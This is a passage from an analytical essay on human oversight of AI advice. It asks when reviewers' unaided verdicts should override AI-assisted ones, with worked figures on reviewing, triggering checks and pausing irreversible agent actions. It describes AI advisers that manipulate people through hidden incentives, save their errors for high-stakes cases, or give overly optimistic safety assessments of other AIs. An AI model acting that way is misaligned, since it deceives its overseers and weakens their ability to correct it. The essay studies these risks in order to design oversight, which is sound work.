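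Reviewers also have reason to keep their unaided judgment when nobody can check the AI's advice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses AI-written assessments of whether another AI is safe to release. An overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone found the error. A reviewer who changes from "unconvincing" to "convincing" because of an argument they cannot test has learned little about whether the assessment is correct. Advice can still deserve trust if people can check how often its source has been right. Few people can check a weather forecaster's calculations, but anyone can count how often it rains after a forecast of rain, and a forecaster with a good record deserves more trust than a person's own guess from looking at the sky.

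An adviser's good record can replace checking its advice only if the adviser would not save its errors for the cases that matter. When it might, Dworczak and Smolin's trust region offers a compromise, because it limits how far one report from the adviser can move a verdict. If people also can't judge the case without help, neither the assisted nor the unaided verdict deserves priority.

An adviser with a stake in the verdict also deserves less weight. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated their options before and after talking to an AI assistant. In emotional situations, their preferences shifted towards harmful options in about 42% of cases when the assistant had a hidden incentive and in 12.8% when it was neutral. An adviser's stake matters less when an opponent with the opposite stake can respond. Both sides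 in a debate have a stake in the verdict, yet the debates run by Carro and colleagues did more good than harm. Advice against the adviser's own interest, such as a coding model's report of a bug in its own program, is easier to believe.

When a question is about a person's values, their unaided answer should normally stand if the AI gave no reason to change it. Suppose someone says they want an assistant to be blunt, then switches to "tactful" after an AI recommends tact without explanation. The recommendation contains no information about what that person values. But if the AI corrects a factual mistake, the revised answer can express the person's values better than the first. For example, someone might call a rule for allocating hospital beds fair because they believe it treats disabled patients equally, then change their verdict when an AI points to the clause that ranks those patients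 lower. Expressed preferences can also be misleading, because users prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

It can make sense to keep an unaided verdict that is probably wrong when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose that approving an AI agent's harmful plan does 20 times as much damage as rejecting a safe one. Approval then makes sense only when the plan is more than about 95% likely to be safe. If reviewers who change from "reject" to "approve" with AI assistance are right 86% of the time, acting on 100 of these changes would do as much damage as rejecting 280 safe plans, while keeping the rejections would mean rejecting 86.

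When missing a problem does more harm than raising a false alarm, that difference favours the more cautious verdict, whether or not the person reached it alone. In the German breast-screening programme, this reasoning favours the assisted verdict, because the alerts that radiologists accepted were worth acting on even though most were false alarms.

### Deciding, triggering a review or blocking a step

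An overseer needs good reason to think the unaided verdict is the better one, given the harm each kind of error would do, before letting it decide a case. Using it to trigger a review requires much less confidence, because the unaided verdict only has to be right often enough to make the reviews worth the effort.

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Unaided reviewers object to 70 of the harmful actions and 990 of the safe ones. They then read the agent's explanations and withdraw 28 of the correct objections and 891 of the mistaken ones.

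| What the overseer does | Harmful actions stopped | Safe actions stopped | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the unaided verdicts | 70 | 990 | 0 |
| Follows the assisted verdicts | 42 | 99 | 0 |
| Follows the assisted verdicts but sends withdrawn objections to review | 70 | 99 | 919 |

The last row holds only if the reviewers make no mistakes. Only 3% of the withdrawn objections were correct, so they should not all determine the outcome. Reviewing them is still worthwhile if preventing one harmful action is worth more than about 33 reviews. The agent's explanation might persuade the second reviewer too, so they should give a verdict before seeing it, as a tiebreaker does in the hybrid confirmation tree.

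Blocking only irreversible steps is a narrower power. An objection might pause the deletion of a database or the release of a model until the review is finished, while easily reversible actions go ahead. If one in 20 proposals is irreversible and reviewers object to those at the same rate as to others, about 53 of the 1,060 objections would cause a delay. A pause with no deadline amounts to a veto, so the overseer also has to set a time limit and say who can lift the pause.

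Blocking works only if waiting is reasonably safe. Pausing an urgent security fix leaves a system open to attack, so a reviewer's unaided objection could do more harm than the error it was meant to prevent. The critic of the post about persuasive AIs raised a broader version of this problem, that decision-makers might have to defer to AI on a massive scale if they could no longer understand their situation and the simple default actions had become catastrophic.
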